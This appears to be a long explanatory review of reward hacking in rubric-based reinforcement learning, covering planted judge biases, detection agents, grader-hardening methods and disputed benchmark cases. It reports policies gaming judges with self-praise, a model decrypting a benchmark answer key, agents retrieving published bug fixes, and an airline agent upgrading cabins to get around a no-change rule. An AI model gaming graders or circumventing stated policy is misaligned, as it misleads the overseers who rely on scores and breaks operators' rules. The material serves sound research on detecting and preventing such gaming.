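In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began or which of the judge's weaknesses the policy exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the weakness themselves. One judge scored each reply against the rubric. Another checked for one irrelevant feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The researchers trained the policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, on the total. Since they had the two scores separately, they could see which one was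 rising.

They planted a bonus for each of four features in turn: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the reply's own quality, and a fixed output format. For each feature, they did one training run on health questions and one on general instructions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The policy never learned to use blessings on general instructions or the fixed format on health questions, perhaps because such replies were too rare there for training to reinforce.

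Hacking began at widely different steps. Wang and colleagues marked its start as the step by which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring replies. They then compared that step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. For example, if 20% of good replies and 32% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

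| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy was slower to exploit features that correlated with bad replies, plausibly because ordinary training on the rubric reinforces a feature when good replies happen to contain it and discourages it when they don't. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the order stayed the same when the team changed the size of the bonus. A short trial may also miss a flaw, since a run can look healthy for hundreds of steps before the policy finds it.

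Once hacking began, every feature except the fixed format spread quickly. The model was also less reliable at producing this format on request, succeeding 66% of the time compared with at least 95% for the others. A more capable policy might not have been held back in this way.

On tests of the relevant skill, hacked policies did worse than a policy trained without the bonus. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and clean training raised that to 47.4. The self-praising policy fell to 36.1, but the policy that had learned the favoured words scored 44.4, still above the untrained model. General chat tests showed the damage less reliably. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of replies, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge in that test rewards some of the same habits.

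They also built an AI agent that reads training logs and tries to work out when hacking began. It sees the prompts, replies, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early replies with late ones, guesses what shortcut the model is using, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it became common. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six hacked runs, 82 of them from the fixed format. General coding agents built on Claude Code also found hacking in every run but dated it less accurately, with total errors from 198 to 420 steps. Simple monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single self-satisfied reply may look harmless, and the pattern appears only when someone compares replies from different stages of training.

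All six of those runs contained hacking, so the totals don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Each run also had a single planted flaw with a large bonus. Real judges have several weaker biases at once, which would probably make it harder to tell when hacking began.

### Gaming that spreads beyond the training task

Learning to game a grader may also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the grader. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. *School of Reward Hacks*, a paper cited in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), reports this in language models that learned to hack harmless tasks.

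One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. The idea is that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the request and drops it when the request is gone. Anthropic cites work by Tan and colleagues in which the technique prevented emergent misalignment, and work by Azarbal and colleagues in which using it during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking. In its own tests, Anthropic found that good inoculation prompts are hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

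*Conditional misalignment* warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it. A developer who has used one of these interventions should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the training tasks as well as on ordinary conversation.

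## Making a grader harder to game during training

A developer who finds a policy gaming its grader can change the judge, the rubric, how far training may move the policy, or what the judge sees. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on small policies and with one run per setting, so the evidence is stronger on which changes can help than on how much they help.

### How good the judge has to be

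Using a better judge seems an obvious way to make a grader harder to game, but it is expensive because training needs a verdict on every criterion for every reply. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much better judges improve the trained model. They compared the verdicts of 52 language models with those of Claude Opus 4.6 on answers to hard HealthBench questions, and chose 12 models whose verdicts matched on 51% to 90% of criteria. They used these judges to train Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the largest policy on PRBench's legal and finance tasks as well. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained policies on held-out tasks.

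The table shows six of the judges on the hard HealthBench questions. F1 measures how well a judge's "met" verdicts match those of the three frontier models.

| Training judge | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
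| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Two judges had the same F1 score of 0.76, yet the policies trained with them included some of the best and the worst. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge collapsed, and Plesner and colleagues don't know why. Training with LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to chance, made the two smaller policies worse than they were before training. The smallest policy's replies shrank from an average of 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

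F1 may be a poor guide to a judge's usefulness in training because it counts all criteria equally, while the reward weights them and GRPO uses only the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. As with reward variance, a judge can be accurate overall and still provide little information about the replies that one policy writes. Plesner and colleagues also measured agreement on fixed answers, before any policy had adapted to the judge.

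Their main practical result is that training the 8-billion-parameter policy with Gemma 4 26B as the judge captured 95% of the available gain and cut grading costs by 98.8%, averaged over the three kinds of task. The gain is relative to the best judge they trained with, while the saving is relative to the frontier judges, which were too expensive to train with. The result therefore doesn't show how much better a policy would be if Claude Opus 4.6 had graded its training.

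They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it did. Picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, which requires no training runs, captured 82% of the gain on average but only 46% on the mixed set of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy learned to exploit a cheap judge, but the judges were different. Theirs was GPT-4o-mini, and the one that held up was GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is also cheap, costing $0.08 in Plesner and colleagues' screening, compared with $1.43 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same material. A low price therefore doesn't mean that a policy will exploit the judge.

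Plesner and colleagues didn't test for gaming, and their frontier judges used the same rubrics as the training judges, so their scores can't reveal faults that the rubrics omit. The length of the replies gives some reason to suspect such faults. On PRBench, the average reply grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, and by the end 35% to 96% of replies reached it. Whether readers would want the extra text is unknown. Both studies have authors who work for companies that sell training data, Handshake AI in Plesner's case and Scale AI in Mahmoud's, and both companies benefit if developers keep training on rubrics.

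### Gains that need no correct signal

A policy can also improve when its rewards carry no useful information. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate at mathematics when trained with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists three such rewards. One gives each answer 1 or 0 at random. Another gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third finds the most common answer among the model's attempts and, if that answer is wrong, rewards every attempt that matches it.

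Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes the training as activating memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines clipping, a step in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. It finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are. Its researchers believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's.

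A higher benchmark score after training doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the grader. Plesner and colleagues may have found an example. The verdicts of one grader, LFM2 24B, barely correlated with those of the frontier judges, yet the largest policy's score on hard questions still rose from 0.16 to 0.21. A control run with random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on the grader.

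Random errors also do less harm than one might expect. In an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues cite, randomly reversing up to 20% of unit-test results lowered a coding policy's score by only about one point. A policy can learn to cause systematic errors, such as a judge's tendency to credit vague statements, but not random ones. A developer choosing between judges should therefore consider the kinds of mistakes each makes as well as the number.

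### Penalising faults

A policy trained on a rubric that mostly lists desirable content tends to include more of everything. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid scores the same as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

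A developer can add criteria that subtract points for padding, false claims or other faults. The penalty has to be in place before every reply has the fault. Under GRPO, if every reply in a group opens by praising itself, they all lose the same number of points and the penalty has no effect.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses extra criteria to prevent gaming. Its training method, RIFL, is for models that have to follow many instructions at once, sometimes over several turns of conversation. One model, trained on examples written by experts, writes the rubrics, and another, trained on human verdicts, applies them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the extra criteria as a fixed set that penalises known failures.

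RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 percentage points on He and colleagues' own benchmark of 1,645 prompts, which credits a reply only if it meets every criterion. They report that each part of the method helped, but the 6.7 points are the combined effect of all the parts.

A fixed list can only cover faults that somebody knew about in advance. It can penalise self-praise on every prompt, but it will miss a fault that appears only in answers about limewater.

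### Updating the rubric during training

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria in what the policy is currently writing. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current policy and a control model each write eight replies to a prompt. The control is either the policy before training or a recent version of it.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the replies in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
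3. It turns the differences that matter into new weighted criteria, with instructions to separate helpful replies from "those gaming the system".
4. The program merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. The judge grades the policy's replies on the old and new criteria together, and training continues as usual.

The model can find new criteria more easily by comparing two replies than by reading one. The instructions also forbid criteria that don't come from either reply, which prevents the model from adding requirements based on its general knowledge.

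The method is meant to catch habits such as self-praise, which Rezaei and colleagues describe as a known problem in rubric training. When a policy writes "The following advice is the most relevant", the judge often grades the advice as relevant because of that claim. If the control model doesn't praise its own answers, comparing the two can expose the difference.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose an ideal rubric exists and the developer has written only part of it. Then

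error in the training update ≤ c × total weight of the missing criteria

where c depends on the policy. If the patient's rubric lacks a criterion worth 4 points and another worth 2, the missing weight is 6, and adding the first reduces it to 2. This lowers the maximum possible error, though not necessarily the actual one. It also assumes that the judge marks correctly and that the new criterion belongs in the ideal rubric. A bad criterion would introduce a new error.

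In training runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over the human-written rubrics alone. The tests included fixed rubrics with none of the new criteria, so the policy couldn't score well on them merely by meeting criteria the method had invented. Any changing rubric needs a fixed test, because a training score of 0.7 may refer to different criteria at different steps.

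This adds eight comparisons per prompt at every step, plus the extra grading. The general-purpose prompts had 10.4 human-written criteria on average, so eight more nearly double the judge's work.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web and has to support every non-trivial claim with evidence it retrieved. Evolving rubrics seem well suited to this task because a person writing a rubric in advance can't know which sources the assistant will find.

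### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the same rubric but grade on a different random subset of its criteria at each training step. A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut every time. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the content. If the random selection leaves out that criterion half the time, the shortcut is rewarded only half as often.

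GRPO compares the scores of replies within a group, so the grader must apply the same criteria to all of them. The program therefore draws one random selection of criteria per prompt at each step, and always keeps at least three.

Dropping criteria at random doesn't favour honest replies on average. Suppose two replies are each 6 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

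expected lead = (1 − f) × full lead

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squared contributions

With f = 0.5, both replies keep an expected lead of 3 points, but its variance is 0.25 × 36 = 9 for the first and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for the second. The reward for doing well on one criterion is much noisier than the reward for being better all round, and noise slows learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

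GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 policies during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each policy's replies to prompts from other datasets. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
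| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout changed the best score very little and mainly slowed the later decline. With half the criteria dropped, the ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Without dropout, replies late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

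Dropping about 60% of the criteria made the HealthBench-Hard score slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. The researchers also tried giving more weight to criteria on which replies in a group differed, but this did worse than leaving the weights alone, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria state the same requirement and the program drops each half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 points higher than ordinary dropout on HealthBench-Hard and 1.5 points higher on ResearchQA with the 8-billion-parameter policy.

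The smaller gains may be noise. The 4-billion-parameter policy had the largest reported gain on HealthBench-Hard, 3.0 points, rising from 23.2% with no criteria dropped to 26.2% with half dropped. Dropping half the criteria for this policy was the only ordinary dropout setting the team ran twice, and the other run scored 23.1%. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is more convincing. Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, so trying it adds little compute.

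### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for loopholes before training by asking a language model to write a bad answer that scores well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test how well language models write rubrics.

Their benchmark has 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that the documents can't answer. An honest reply has to say so. Each task also has a certificate, a list of what a reply may and may not claim. The rubric writer never sees it. The test has four stages:

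1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores that answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate but scores at least as highly as the honest one.

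One question asked for a single exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials and gave no such probability, but Claude Sonnet's rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%". The attacker answered "0.0%" and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against 8% of Claude Opus 5's rubrics and 26% of GPT-5.4-mini's, with the others in between. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, attack success rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that rewards decisive answers failed on 64% of these tasks, and seven of the eleven models did worse. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed, so someone who already knows what the evidence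 supports can grade the tasks safely.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped, but not enough. On the 45 hard tasks, attacks on Claude Opus 5's rubrics fell from 36% to 22%, on GPT-5.6 Sol's from 42% to 36%, and on Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%. Only the last change was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

The exact rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificates in the last stage. Qin and colleagues took 45 attacks by GPT-5.5 on Claude Opus 5's rubrics and changed only that model. Claude Opus 5 judged 33.3% of the attacks successful, Gemini 3.8 Flash 66.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 75.6%. The benchmark shows that generated rubrics have loopholes, but it can't precisely measure how common they are, and it gives little evidence of how often a policy in training would find them.

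Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, go further and repair the loopholes. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps:

- **Attack.** A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate quality judge, which can't see the rubric, has to confirm the defect.
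- **Repair.** Another model makes a small change to the rubric. The method keeps the change only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Averaged over nine test sets, the rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which compares strong answers, and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a full bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no attack. Longer rubrics didn't cause the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

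Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Chasing the Tail*'s method had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, 40.0% to 39.6%, but RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9% after a correction for length. This suggests RubricArmor's policy relied less on long answers. These results are only indirect evidence about gaming, because the researchers didn't track a stronger judge's scores during training, and the final judge, GPT-4.1, is closely related to the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

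Each rubric needs several rounds of calls to language models, but the developer makes them only once, before training. The same language model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it doesn't recognise can survive every round, and a mistaken objection can become a criterion in the rubric.

### Limiting the policy

Developers can also accept that the grader has flaws and limit how far the policy goes in exploiting them. The most common limit is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. He and colleagues write the training objective as

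average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As in the earlier calculation with β, training that fully maximises this objective multiplies each reply's probability by e^(score ÷ β) before rescaling. Suppose 1% of the starting model's replies contain self-praise, and the judge wrongly gives those replies an extra 0.5 but otherwise scores all replies equally:

| β | Replies with self-praise after training |
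|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% |

A strong penalty keeps the habit rare. But the same table would apply if the extra 0.5 were for correctly telling patients to get emergency care. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves and not on whether it moves in a good direction, so a β that blocks the shortcut also blocks an equally rewarded improvement. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. (The values of β in the table don't carry over to GRPO, which rescales the scores.)

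Practice varies. Plesner and colleagues used no effective KL penalty, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001.

An ensemble limits the policy by requiring high scores from several reward models at once. Suppose three models score an honest reply 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and a padded one 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. The padded reply has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.67, but the lower minimum, 0.3 against 0.6, so training on the minimum would favour the honest reply. If the third model also gave the padded reply 0.9, the padded reply would win either way. Models trained on the same human comparisons are likely to reward the same flaws. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also point out that a developer has to train and run the extra models, whereas randomly omitting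 criteria works somewhat like an ensemble without needing them.

Early stopping means keeping the policy from before its true quality began to fall. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' ResearchQA experiment, it would have helped more than dropout. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200, while the policy trained with half the criteria dropped averaged 57.4% between steps 400 and 600. Picking the best score afterwards slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, but the gap is large.

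It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for every reply. The self-internalization gap is an alternative to these checks that needs no second judge. Stopping early doesn't fix the grader, though, so the policy also loses any useful learning it could still have gotten from the grader's scores.

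### What the grader should see

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A grader that reads it might catch a policy planning to exploit a test. But if the grader's verdict affects the reward, training can teach the policy to write innocent-looking reasoning while its answers stay the same. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during training.

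## Deciding on an output that meets the goal but not the answer key

A stricter grader is harder to game, but it can also reject good work that its author didn't anticipate. When a reviewer finds such work among the failures, someone has to decide whether it deserves credit. This is harder when the score also trains the model, because the decision then affects what the model learns.

### Three ways to miss the key

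Suppose an airline's AI agent has to move a customer to an earlier flight, and the answer key lists one change to the booking. The agent might make that change but record the time as "2:30 PM" where the key has "14:30". It might get the customer onto the flight through steps that the airline's rules permit but the key's writer didn't consider. Or it might free a seat by cancelling another customer's booking, which no rule forbids because the writer assumed no agent would do it.

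Hardly anyone disputes the time format case. The result is right, so the fix is to correct the comparison, as Anthropic did for the rounded numbers in CORE-Bench. If the task asked for a 24-hour time, though, the format is part of the goal and the failure is fair. People do disagree about unforeseen routes and broken limits, partly because the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two results from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts with a pivotal move, Move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol. In the other result, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

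Both programs found an unexpected way to get a high reward. Move 37 was good because it was legal and winning is the whole goal in Go, while the height of a block's face only roughly indicates whether the block has been stacked. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. A person has to compare the result with what the designer wanted, which the designer may not have written down.

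### The flight change that the policy seemed to forbid

The best-known disputed case comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark from Sierra, which builds customer service agents. The agent under test talks to a customer played by another language model, uses tools that change a simulated booking system, and has to follow a written company policy.

The airline's policy forbids changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest fare. In some tasks a customer with such a ticket asks for a change, and the answer key requires the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to help instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* prints the model's reasoning about a customer who wanted to fly two days later. The policy also allowed all reservations, "including basic economy", to change cabin as long as the flights stayed the same. The model planned to upgrade the ticket to economy or business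 first, so that the policy would then allow the flight change. It noted that this would cost the customer more. The grader marked the attempt as a failure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a second route, in which the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". It also describes an optional last step in the upgrade route, moving the customer back down to a cheaper cabin after changing the flights. Several versions of the model found these routes without being told to look for them.

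Anthropic's engineering guide says the model failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user, and its launch post calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". But the system card says the route led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent", and treats it as a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. The launch post also says that clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

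These descriptions agree on the facts but use different standards: the customer's interest, the wording of the policy, and its apparent purpose. The claim about purpose needs some caution because Sierra, not Anthropic, wrote the policy. The answer key suggests that Sierra wanted a refusal, but Sierra may just not have thought of upgrading first.

Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the Airline tasks and submitted the corrections to Sierra. The scores on the two versions were:

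| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 |

A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. The corrections covered several faults in the tasks and grading as well as the loopholes, so the table doesn't show how many points the models lost by taking the upgrade route. But the original version distorted comparisons between models. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on it, even though they were 10 points apart on the corrected tasks. Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1 also disappeared. Anthropic advises against using the original Airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

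### Whose goal counts

The customer wants to fly two days later at an acceptable price, the airline wants whatever its rule is meant to achieve, and the benchmark's author wants to know whether an agent can be trusted with a company's policy. An output can serve one of these goals and fail another, so saying that it "met the goal" is incomplete without saying whose goal.

A real airline might have welcomed the upgrade. Live and Let's Fly, a travel blog, argues that American Airlines keeps its basic economy tickets restrictive partly to make the next fare look more attractive. American reported a five-point rise in the rate of passengers paying to move up to that fare. NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*, a consumer guide, tells travellers that upgrading can sometimes help them avoid a change fee. An airline can therefore ban changes to basic economy flights and still want to sell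 upgrades, though these examples don't establish what Sierra intended for its fictional airline.

The optional downgrade is harder to defend. If the airline refunds the difference in fare, the customer ends up with a basic economy ticket on new dates and has paid nothing for the flexibility, so the restriction has no effect. A grader could therefore reasonably accept the upgrade followed by a flight change, but reject the same steps followed by a downgrade.

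The benchmark's purpose might justify a stricter ruling. An agent that an upset customer can persuade to make exceptions is a risk to a company, whatever the policy says about cabins. Anthropic reports that empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. When a simulated customer needed to rebook after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". An airline would want to know whether a customer who gave no reason would get the same offer.

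Krakovna and colleagues similarly describe how the judgment depends on the evaluator's purpose. A researcher testing a learning algorithm on video games may count exploiting a loophole as a success, because it shows that the algorithm is good at finding reward. But someone who wants a robot arm to stack blocks can't use one that flips them over instead.

### The case for crediting the outcome

Designers can't foresee every valid way to meet a goal, and more capable models find more of them. An answer key that accepts only the expected approach can therefore penalise a model for being more capable. In the SWE-bench audits, some working repairs failed because the agent had chosen a different function name. To avoid this, Anthropic recommends grading the result rather than the steps the agent took to reach it.

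*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues against relying on outcomes alone, but it also presents the opposing view, which it calls "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has shown a real capability, and evaluators should not dictate its method. Evaluators who worry about costly or dangerous actions can test for those separately.

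This view is harder to defend when a model gets the right answers by the wrong means. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. Answers from the key are correct, so a grader that checks only the outcome gives them full marks. But the score is meant to predict how well the model will find facts that nobody has collected in a key, and these answers provide no evidence about that.

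The problem can affect a large share of a benchmark's results. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. Programmers have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Pro, so an agent can sometimes find the fix in the project's history or on the web. Cursor's auditing agent concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the tasks the model solved. That figure depends on an automated auditor's judgement, but Opus's score also fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted the internet, which is more direct evidence that the model relied on them.

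A programmer at work who finds a published fix for a bug should use it, but a model that does so ruins a test of whether it can repair a bug that nobody has fixed. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction in their reply to "a win is a win". A benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so evaluators need to ask whether the agent would still succeed if the tools or environment changed slightly. Outcome grading works well when only the result matters, as in a game of Go, but most benchmark results matter only as evidence about other tasks.

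### The case for keeping the written key

A fixed answer key applies the same test to every model. Unlike the key's author, anyone who amends it after models have been tested knows which ones will benefit. Anthropic corrected the Airline tasks after its new model had failed some of them, and that model's score rose more than those of the two older Claude models in the table. The corrections may all be right, but readers have reason to want someone outside Anthropic to check them.

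Amendments also tend to raise scores, because developers mostly look for grading errors among the failures, so undeserved passes stay in the total.

Careful reviewers sometimes disagree about which results to overturn. Kirgis and colleagues checked all 50 tasks in the airline section of the original τ-Bench and found fault with 25. They later learned that a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same tasks and found fault with 24. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (82%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

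Language models flagged more tasks as faulty than the human reviewers did. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. They caught nearly all of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had found faulty, but the human reviewers considered 12 of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and 9 of those Sonnet flagged to be sound. A model can therefore help find disputed results, but a developer who let it make the final decision would excuse too many failures.

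Using the same key for every model, however, doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the key's errors affect one model more than another, as they did with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, keeping the key fixed preserves a misleading result. The concern about convenient revisions is still a good reason to correct a published benchmark's key only in a new version.

### What pass rates hid in τ-Bench Airline

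Kirgis and colleagues used log analysis, which means they systematically examined what agents received, did and produced, not just whether the agents passed. They had results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Language models then compared the transcripts with the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

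Of the 25 faulty tasks, eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a customer's date of birth that didn't match the record. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, which sometimes led the simulated customer away from the intended conversation. In the other nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. For example, it required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, or to issue a travel certificate when the conditions for one weren't met. An agent could pass these nine tasks only by breaking the policy.

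The researchers measured pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. If the average was 20.8% over 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 sound ones, it must have been about 1.6% over the faulty ones. Nearly every agent scored zero on the faulty half, so removing it almost doubles the average even though scores on the sound tasks stay the same. The researchers had also searched for faults partly among tasks with very low pass rates. The new figure is a better estimate of how reliable the agents are on sound tasks, but it doesn't show how they would have done on repaired versions of the faulty ones.

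The transcripts also showed failures that a pass rate does not distinguish from ordinary ones. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent to break the policy. A language model read the transcripts and counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, so the exact ratio matters less than how much two agents with the same score could differ in what they would cost a company.

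### Giving the outcome and the means separate marks

One way to keep this information is to grade the outcome and the means separately. One mark records whether the customer got what they asked for, and another records whether the agent kept to the rules it had been given:

| What the agent did for a basic economy customer | Customer's request | Stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to change the flight | Not met | Kept |
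| Upgraded the cabin, then changed the flight | Met | Kept |
| Changed the flight without upgrading | Met | Broken |
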